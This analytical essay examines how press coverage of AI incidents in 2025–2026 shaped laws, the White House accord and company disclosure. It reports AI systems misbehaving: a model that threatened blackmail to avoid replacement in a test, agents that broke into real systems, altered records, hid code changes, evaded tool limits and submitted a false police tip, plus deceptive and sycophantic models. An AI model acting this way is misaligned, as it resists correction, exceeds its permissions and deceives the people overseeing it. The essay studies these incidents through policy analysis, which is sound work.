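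News reports brought the cases to the attention of legislators, regulators and other parents. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. The best direct evidence of the coverage's influence is Character.AI's October 2025 announcement, which gave recent news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for ending open-ended chats for minors. The announcement doesn't show that the press mattered more than the lawsuits, because a company has reasons to leave its lawyers' advice out of such a statement.

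Whether the law fits the cause is more doubtful. SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Their operators must:

- tell people that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled;
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
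- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from those minors;
- report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time.

Some of these duties address problems that neither case seems to have involved. Setzer knew that the character was not a real person, and his app displayed a notice saying so. ChatGPT had already referred Raine to crisis services, more than 100 times according to OpenAI. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. A law aimed at those faults would require companies to test their safeguards over long conversations and to act when their systems detect a crisis.

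The companies went further than the law on some of these points. OpenAI's parental controls can alert a parent when its systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress, which comes closer to addressing the failure that the Raines describe. The controls work only if parent and child have linked their accounts, and an alert could make things worse for a child whose parents are the problem. Character.AI's decision removed the kind of conversation that Setzer had been having. Newsom vetoed the bill that most directly addressed the alleged cause. It would have barred companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, and he feared that it would amount to a total ban for young people.

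Still, unlike voluntary changes, SB 243 covers small apps that no newspaper has investigated, binds companies even after attention fades, and gives families a clear standard to sue under. Its yearly reports will also count referrals to crisis services, which incident databases don't, but a rise could mean that more users are in danger or that the chatbots have become better at detecting it. Nobody yet knows whether the law has prevented any deaths.

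### Washington after September 2026

Several proposals were already circulating when the alarm of September 2026 began. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that led to a voluntary, confidential process for reviewing advanced models before release. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, AI policy advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the review framework (ARI (2026)), but they must have prepared the letter earlier.

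The White House also had a plan, which would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) based on a July copy. Kingdon's theory suggests that the coverage would help whichever proposal the people in power already liked.

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, or their deputies, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for the most advanced models. Companies monitor their own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties,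 though its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers may one day codify the measures.

The coverage probably explains the accord's timing. Two weeks earlier Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president, and nothing suggests he would have gathered six companies to discuss auditors without the coverage. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence, which is a reason to sign only if the public is uneasy. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

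The incidents had more influence on the accord's content. Companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had done so. Extinction led the news in September, but this promise, about a kind of failure that had already happened, is the accord's most specific. The coverage made Washington act, but it did not change the kind of action Washington preferred. The accord relies on self-regulation without a new agency, as the White House had wanted since at least July.

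According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies later agreed to form safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first review by an independent board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies agreed to these dates in early December, well after the story had left the front pages, so the accord was more than a publicity gesture. The midterm elections had also taken place by then, and the companies may have been preparing for a less friendly Congress.

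The nuclear industry's institute was also a form of self-policing, which makes it a useful comparison. But it worked alongside a regulator that could shut down a plant and had inspectors at every site. The accord has no such regulator behind it, so an AI company that hires a lenient auditor or ignores a strict one faces embarrassment at most.

Amodei's plan would fill some of these gaps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. The evaluators would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

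Amodei had argued for federal transparency rules in 2025, and his September essay was a large part of the news, so coverage can't have created this position. It plausibly gave the plan a bigger audience and made it easier for rivals to publicly back a slowdown, but it did not persuade the White House. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit.

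Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A widely signed public statement had already called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, and the alarm gave the bill's sponsors a good moment to act on the idea.

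This bill comes closer than the other proposals to what Kuran and Sunstein feared. If its list of precursors covers existing products, as Reason's headline claims, the bill would heavily burden ordinary users to prevent a danger that those products may not pose. But the bill has not passed, so it has done little harm, and in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Two months of argument had led at least one sponsor to a more precise target, which is some evidence that a legislature can correct a first draft written in alarm.

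The midterm elections may matter more than any of these proposals. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, which changes the politics that had held back binding rules. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called in September for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime". Members who share his view will then be able to schedule hearings.

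The September coverage contributed little to the result. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reported that candidates who did campaign on AI talked about job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. Two of those were among the strongest themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test a year earlier, but extinction was not. If reporting on AI influenced these campaigns, stories about teenagers and chatbots probably had more effect than stories about extinction.

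A new federal law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. He may sign something narrow, most likely on protecting children, since Republicans such as Hawley have led on that issue. The White House proposal to override state AI laws could instead weaken regulation. California's chatbot rules might not survive it, depending on the exemptions Congress writes for child safety. Committees will debate those exemptions with far fewer reporters watching than in September.

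## Whether bad coverage makes AI companies more careful

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products after suicides linked to their chatbots, before any law required it. Bad coverage can work that fast because companies expect it to lose them customers, staff, investors or political goodwill. If this reputational pressure is strong enough, alarmed reporting could make AI safer even when legislators do nothing.

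### The press as a soft regulator

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary game theory, a method for studying which behaviour spreads when people copy others who are doing better. Its mathematical model has no courts, laws or inspectors, so the only penalty for a careless AI developer is losing customers.

In each round, one user meets one developer, whose product is either safe or unsafe. The developer earns a benefit *b* if the user adopts the product, and making it safe costs an extra *c*. The user gains from a safe product and loses more from an unsafe one, but can't tell them apart. Some users adopt everything, some adopt nothing, and others follow a news outlet. The unreliable outlet is free and right half the time. Users pay a little to follow the reliable one, which investigates and is right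 with probability *q*.

| What the user does | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns | Gain from being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts everything | *b* − *c* | *b* | −*c* |
| Adopts nothing | −*c* | 0 | −*c* |
| Follows the unreliable outlet | 0.5*b* − *c* | 0.5*b* | −*c* |
| Follows the reliable outlet | *qb* − *c* | (1 − *q*)*b* | (2*q* − 1)*b* − *c* |

Only users who follow the reliable outlet give developers a reason to spend money on safety. If *s* is their share of all users, safety pays when

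(2*q* − 1) × *b* × *s* > *c*

Suppose the benefit is 0.4 and safety costs 0.1, values that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues used. If the reliable outlet is right 90% of the time, the left side is 0.32 × *s*, so more than about 31% of users must follow it. If it is right only 60% of the time, the left side can't exceed 0.08, which is less than the cost of safety, so developers will cut corners even if every user follows the outlet. The units are invented, so 31% is not an estimate of how many ChatGPT users would have to follow the news. But the formula implies that coverage will most easily get companies to fix faults that are cheap to fix.

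### Alarm about everything

The model has a single number for accuracy, so an outlet is as likely to condemn a safe product as to approve an unsafe one. Alarmed outlets are more likely to condemn. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave bias for future work, but a small extension of their formula can deal with part of it. If *h* is the hit rate for unsafe products and *f* the false-alarm rate for safe ones, users who heed warnings adopt 1 − *f* of the safe products and 1 − *h* of the unsafe ones. The difference between those shares is *h* − *f*, which replaces (2*q* − 1):

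(*h* − *f*) × *b* × *s* > *c*

The table applies this to the two imaginary newsrooms from earlier, treating their rates as if they described products. The benefit and cost are the same as before.

| Press | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *h* − *f* | Share of users who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable outlet in the model | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 31% |
| Eager newsroom | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 42% |
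| Cautious newsroom | 50% | 4% | 0.46 | 54% |
| Warns about every product | 100% | 100% | 0 | No share is enough |
| Never warns | 0% | 0% | 0 | No share is enough |

The eager newsroom gives developers a stronger reason to be careful than the cautious one does, even though more than two-thirds of its alarms were false. Developers care how much worse the press will treat an unsafe product than a safe one, and that difference doesn't depend on how rare unsafe products are.

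A story that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems gives OpenAI a reason to do better than its rivals. Warnings about every product, or that AI may kill everyone, give no company that reason, because careful and careless developers get the same coverage. General alarm can still affect the whole industry through politics, as it did before the White House accord, but it does little through customers.

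### Why careful reading comes and goes

Following a reliable outlet isn't always worth the trouble. Suppose that a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and that the reliable outlet costs 0.05 and is right 90% of the time. If a share *y* of developers are safe, the average results are:

- following the outlet: 0.44*y* − 0.13
- adopting everything: 1.2*y* − 0.8
- adopting nothing: 0

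Following the outlet is the best choice only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Above that range, users do better by trusting every developer and avoiding the cost of the news. Below it, they do better by not using AI.

Good coverage could lose its audience if it makes developers safer. In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, reliable outlets gained followers and developers became safer, but users then stopped following the outlets and adopted every product. Unsafe developers took advantage of this until users found reliable news worth paying for again, and the cycle repeated.

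Some simulations collapsed instead, ending with no safe products and no users. In two runs with a higher cost of safety, the population kept cycling when half the developers started out safe, but collapsed when 45% did. Of more than a million starting mixes of behaviour, 38.6% led to collapse. Collapse was less permanent in simulations with 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally changed behaviour at random, because a few experiments with safe products could restart the cycle.

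The model depends on users leaving when they distrust a product, and Americans mostly haven't left. Fortune (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of respondents said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, yet use keeps rising. Users may find a chatbot useful enough to put up with its faults, or their employer may have chosen it for them.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only harm to a product's own users, such as bad medical advice or leaked conversations. It leaves out harm to bystanders. A person who stops using ChatGPT is no safer if OpenAI's agents escape, and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a different chatbot. Each user in the model also follows only one outlet, while real readers see conflicting reports.

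### Whether accurate reporting pays

The reliable outlet always investigates, however little it earns from doing so. In a companion model, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let commentators decide whether to investigate. Commentators gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. They do better by investigating when

share of users who follow them × chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

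If everyone follows the media and guesses are wrong half the time, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile when the reward and penalty total more than 1, and one that costs 5 is worthwhile when they total more than 10. When the reward and penalty were both low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

The penalty for a wrong report depends on readers finding out that it was wrong, and readers of AI warnings seldom do. This is a serious problem for AI coverage, because an outlet can publish a warning about the next ten years without checking much and lose little.

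Balabanova and colleagues also added regulators, who could police developers at a cost or do nothing. When commentators investigated developers accurately, developers built safe products even without effective regulation, and regulators stopped making an effort. When commentators investigated the regulators instead, enforcement became more important. Reporters who cover only companies may therefore make it easier for regulators to neglect their work, which would leave little protection if the reporting later declined. These results come from invented payoffs, so evidence from real cases is needed to measure how much pressure coverage puts on companies.

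### Google's answers and OpenAI's contracts

In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers at the top of its search results. One answer suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. It went viral, and news outlets reported it. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the episode, lists some of the "more than a dozen technical improvements" that followed. Google kept the feature but limited the use of satire and forum advice, and tightened the rules for health questions.

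The coverage clearly sped up the repairs, and Google wrote that it was explaining itself because of the attention. But the attention didn't match the danger well. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before an answer to that question went viral. Many of the shared screenshots were fake, including ones about depression and smoking during pregnancy, so some of the alarm was about answers Google never gave. Google also had its own strong reason to fix the answers, since its business depends on people trusting its search results. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* argues that whenever Google slows down or reverses course on AI search, it will do so because that benefits Google.

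The press made a clearer difference to OpenAI's exit agreements. Also in May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from disparaging the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses after the report. Former employees who had signed could not easily complain in public, so a reporter with leaked documents was one of the few people who could expose the practice. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left that same week, and OpenAI also needed to reassure its remaining staff and potential hires, which helps explain why it gave in quickly. But employees could not have put the same pressure on the company while the terms were secret.

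The reform required almost no sacrifice from OpenAI, as the formula would predict, but it was valuable because it made later warnings from insiders more likely. It may also have spread. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an online discussion critical of Anthropic, includes a claim that Anthropic had similar clauses and dropped them only after people criticised OpenAI's.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the chatbot flatter users and praise bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt something was off, but its automated tests and a trial with users had looked good. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

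Users noticed the flattery and posted examples online, so journalists mostly spread a complaint that was already public. OpenAI could also easily restore the previous version. Unlike the imaginary users in the model, many real users in OpenAI's trial had liked the faulty product, so customers alone might have rewarded the fault. The alarmed coverage helped because people who enjoyed the praise could learn from it why the praise might hurt them.

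### Grok's restrictions

The scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 put much more pressure on a company and had weaker results. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that by mid-2025 reports had documented users asking Grok to undress women in photographs. xAI didn't impose its main restrictions until January, and when journalists first asked about the problem that month, the only reply was "legacy media lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

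By the time xAI acted, it also faced the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia and investigations by Britain and the European Union. California announced its own investigation on the same day as the restrictions. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X's app from their stores, which would have hurt X more than bad press. The coverage probably helped bring about the government action, but coverage alone had not been enough in the months before January.

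The details of the restrictions suggest that xAI was responding to both reputational and legal pressure. Grok's account on X, whose images anyone could see, would no longer put real people in revealing clothing for any user in any country. Elsewhere, Grok would refuse to make such images only where they were illegal. In February Reuters found that the account had stopped but that the separate chatbot still made the images when asked. A company worried about its reputation would restrict the public images first, and one worried about the law would restrict images only where they were illegal.

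IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, was still deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Ofcom had found that users who had not verified their age could reach pornography, and X then changed its systems to block their access. Ofcom, which could check one feature and threaten a penalty, got a specific fix that the general uproar had not.

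Grok, xAI's chatbot, gained market share during the scandal over its sexualized images. Its share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, the month of the scandal, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Over the previous eleven months, it had gained an average of about 1.1 points a month. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from the firm that supplied the data, puts Grok's share of daily users lower but shows a similar rise, from 12% to 15.2%. Kantrowitz (2026), who first reported the figures, noted that downloads surged just as the news broke.

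The publicity may have attracted some people who wanted to make such images. But an analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason for Grok's growth, and the figures can't separate the two effects. They do make it very unlikely that there was a large boycott. The soft-regulator model leaves out this case, in which the people harmed were the women and children in the photographs, many of whom had never used Grok and so had no subscription to cancel.

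### Whether alarm advertises AI

Some critics argue that alarmed coverage helps AI companies. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but replaces the excitement with dread. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) similarly argued that the September coverage helped companies overstate what their software can do. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

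This argument shows that alarm weakens the pressure on companies only if alarm makes people think AI is more powerful, leads them to spend or invest more as a result, and brings companies more money than it costs them.

Some evidence suggests that alarm makes AI seem more powerful. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines slightly raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. But people can believe that AI could do great harm without believing that it can do business tasks such as accounting.

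The evidence on spending is mixed. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and the revenue added fell from roughly $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

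Differences in sales growth between quarters don't prove much, because businesses mainly pay for what the models can do. Critics can cite the faster growth in the quarter when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking to release widely. But Anthropic's models were improving quickly, which could explain both the warnings and the sales. Defenders can cite the slower growth in the quarter that included the Hugging Face break-in and the September alarm, though that alarm came in the last three weeks, too late to affect most of the quarter.

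Alarm also has costs, as the fall in stock prices after the first September warnings suggested. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks stories of AI going rogue point to a real investment risk. The analyst expects it to appear as legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and damaged trust among business customers.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, is another test. If talk of extinction attracted investors, this would be the place to use it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the 69,800 words on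 risks in Anthropic's filing with the 15,600 in Meta's.

A long list of risks is weak evidence of marketing, because companies list risks so that investors can't later sue them for hiding any. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Anthropic seems to have wanted investors to see it as a normal company, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that warning of catastrophe helps sell shares.

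The argument is more convincing when narrowed to the claim that alarm about AI in general may help the company with the best reputation for safety. Fortune criticised Amodei for linking Anthropic with safety in a way that implies the rest of the industry is unsafe. Amodei denied that executives' warnings had caused the public's distrust and blamed the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it had promised.

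If worried customers move to the safest company, as the soft-regulator model requires, alarmed coverage rewards careful companies. But this works only if companies' reputations for safety are accurate. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic responded to its own researchers' warnings in September by pointing to its safeguards. Few customers can check such a claim. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks that Anthropic's efforts to prevent harm have always fallen short of its reputation. Khlaaf said the company dropped a "veneer of safety" when it amended one of its main safety principles amid growing competition.

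Customers can also punish a company for being careful. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the models. Nolan reports that Anthropic sees a risk of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the courts rule. Here, the fear of losing customers would push a company towards fewer limits.

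### Decisions that began inside the companies

Some of the careful decisions AI companies made in 2026 don't seem to have started with a news story. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. Journalists could not have prompted the decision by exposing the fault, because only OpenAI's own tests had found it.

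Coverage may still have affected how strict the standard was. In April 2025 OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, but in September 2026 it held back a more important product because of bad test results. The lawsuits over chatbot suicides, the Hugging Face break-in and a Senate inquiry came between those decisions, and models became able to do far more damage. The second decision came about three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when another bad incident would have hurt the company unusually badly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but the coverage, the incidents and the models' growing abilities all gave the company reasons to tighten them.

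On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, but he had been calling for a slowdown since September, and Anthropic would have looked bad if it had raced ahead after publicly asking its rivals to slow down.

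The delay also went further than some readers of the prospectus expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but not slow down on its own. Bode's September claim that nobody was slowing down was no longer quite true.

But the delay required little sacrifice. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic could have chosen a delay that small out of real concern, for its reputation, or for both reasons. A delay of a year would be much better evidence of concern, because few companies would accept one for good publicity alone.

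## Whether alarming headlines make companies disclose less

The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults because OpenAI had tested for them. Much of what outsiders know about AI misbehaviour comes from a company that went looking and reported what it found. Alarmed coverage could therefore do harm by teaching companies to keep quiet, in five steps:

1. Much of the evidence about AI misbehaviour comes from companies' own reports.
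2. Those reports draw alarming headlines.
3. A company that has the same problem and stays silent draws none.
4. Companies notice the difference.
5. They publish less, or stop running tests that might turn up something embarrassing.

The disclosure penalty is the extra bad coverage a company receives because it published a problem it could have kept quiet. There is good evidence for the first two steps and some for the third. The last two are much harder to check, because outsiders can't see which reports a company decided not to write.

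### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document for Claude Opus 4, was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of whether a model might act against its developers' intentions. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had deliberately left it little choice but to accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair, and it often made the threat.

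News coverage focused on that test. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", didn't mention that the company, the engineer and the affair were fictional. The article did, but many people see only the headline.

Anthropic published a longer account a few weeks later, noting that this detail had received "widespread attention". It had run similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and most of them also resorted to blackmail. In one version of the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, the same rate as Claude Opus 4. Google had faced no blackmail headlines in May because nobody had published such a test of Gemini, and this difference in coverage is the best evidence for the third step.

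Later reporting was sometimes more careful. The Jerusalem Post described the setting as simulated and mentioned that other companies' models behaved similarly, though it still led with Claude. A commentary published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, praised Anthropic's openness and guessed that most other developers would have preferred to stay silent. Such praise shows that openness can also win a company some goodwill.

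### When silence pays

Whether alarm discourages disclosure depends on how likely the problem is to come out anyway. Suppose that publishing a problem brings a company a benefit *B*, such as the trust of researchers and regulators, and bad coverage that does damage *D*. If the company keeps quiet, someone else reveals the problem with probability *q*, and coverage of a concealed problem does greater damage, *E*. Publishing is the better choice when

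*B* + *qE* > *D*

In a made-up example, the benefit is 10. Calm coverage does 8 units of damage if the company discloses the incident itself and 24 if someone else exposes it. Alarmed coverage doubles both figures.

| Problem | Chance of exposure | Calm coverage | Alarmed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an internal test | 5% | 11.2 against 8: publish | 12.4 against 16: keep quiet |
| Break-in that the victim has noticed | 60% | 24.4 against 8: publish | 38.8 against 16: publish |

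Alarm makes the company hide the test result, but it gives the company more reason to disclose the break-in. With these numbers, alarm switches from discouraging disclosure to encouraging it when the chance of exposure rises past one in three. Alarming coverage should therefore reduce disclosure mainly for problems that only the company knows about.

### What Anthropic published after the headlines

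Anthropic's reports contained more findings of this kind after the blackmail coverage, which suggests that the coverage did not make the company disclose less. It later published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, which concluded that they posed no significant risk of doing so. A follow-up in 2026 described new cases from tests, including an agent that altered records and another that hid a code change.

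In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, in tests, two of its models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons. It rated the overall risk as low but not negligible. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) put the most alarming phrase in the headline and the risk rating further down.

The company also reported an embarrassing lapse of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The same mistake had switched off the logging, so an outsider would have struggled to discover the lapse. Under the formula, a company afraid of headlines would hide this sort of problem.

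On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It had searched more than 141,000 records of such tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The bad publicity about OpenAI seems to have prompted Anthropic to look for the same fault in its own models.

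In July Anthropic described three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, which had been too favorable to the models. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed, published the full record of the worst one and promised clear criteria for what it would report in future. A company trying to limit bad coverage would have had good reason to keep the July explanation.

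The reports still have gaps. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed a disclosure its own safety policy demanded for Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises an omission from a later system card. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a real choice, in 43% of audit records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But it gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to trust the good results.

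A rising number of reports also doesn't show what share of its known problems a company publishes. If it found 10 problems one year and published 8, then found 50 the next and published 20, its disclosures would more than double while the share fell from 80% to 40%. Anthropic's models became far more capable over this period and its searches for problems grew, so it probably had much more to report.

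Anthropic kept publishing findings after one of them received heavy coverage. It is doubtful how far this applies to other companies, because Anthropic sells itself partly on its reputation for safety and so gains more from openness than most of its rivals would.

### The false tip

The clearest example of a disclosure penalty came in October 2026. Anthropic had instructed a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. The message was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

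The police found out on 7 October, 81 days later, because Anthropic told them. CBS News reported the episode before Anthropic published its own report, in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Landymore (2026) stressed the months of silence in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. The police would probably never have noticed the tip on their own, so Anthropic drew these headlines by disclosing something it could almost certainly have hidden.

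But part of the criticism was about the delay, and that kind of criticism can encourage openness. A company that reads it carefully would learn to search its records sooner and call the victim at once. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic took most of the 81 days to find the tip or knew about it earlier and waited. These problems would need different remedies, and a headline about furious police doesn't distinguish them.

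Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after calling the police. It covers four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than those from the summer. Moon's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, is stronger and fits some of the cases better than others.

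This report held back details that earlier ones had included. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, saying that they had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are sensible, but withholding the names makes the account harder for outsiders to check, and a company that wanted to avoid headlines could give the same reasons.

### When outsiders can publish first

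Fear of exposure can force a company to disclose. Hugging Face had already made the attack public by the time OpenAI came forward in July. Staying silent would then have been risky, since investigators might have traced the agents to OpenAI anyway.

Outside testers put the same pressure on companies. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic released that assessment in October alongside an independent one from the institute. After the institute's August report, Anthropic could only choose whether to add its own explanation.

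Accusations of secrecy may have a similar effect. In September, Collins reported that OpenAI had hidden an earlier event for weeks. In the same month, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such behaviour and includes six reports from the previous six months. The timing suggests that the accusations helped prompt the framework, though OpenAI may already have been preparing it.

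Coverage of OpenAI's six incident reports varied by outlet. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, used the word "rogue," which OpenAI had avoided, while ABC News ran a calmer Associated Press story, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). A company deciding whether to disclose can expect both kinds of coverage and may plan for the harsher kind.

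### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also disclose information, and they can be punished for it. On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported the company's explanation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

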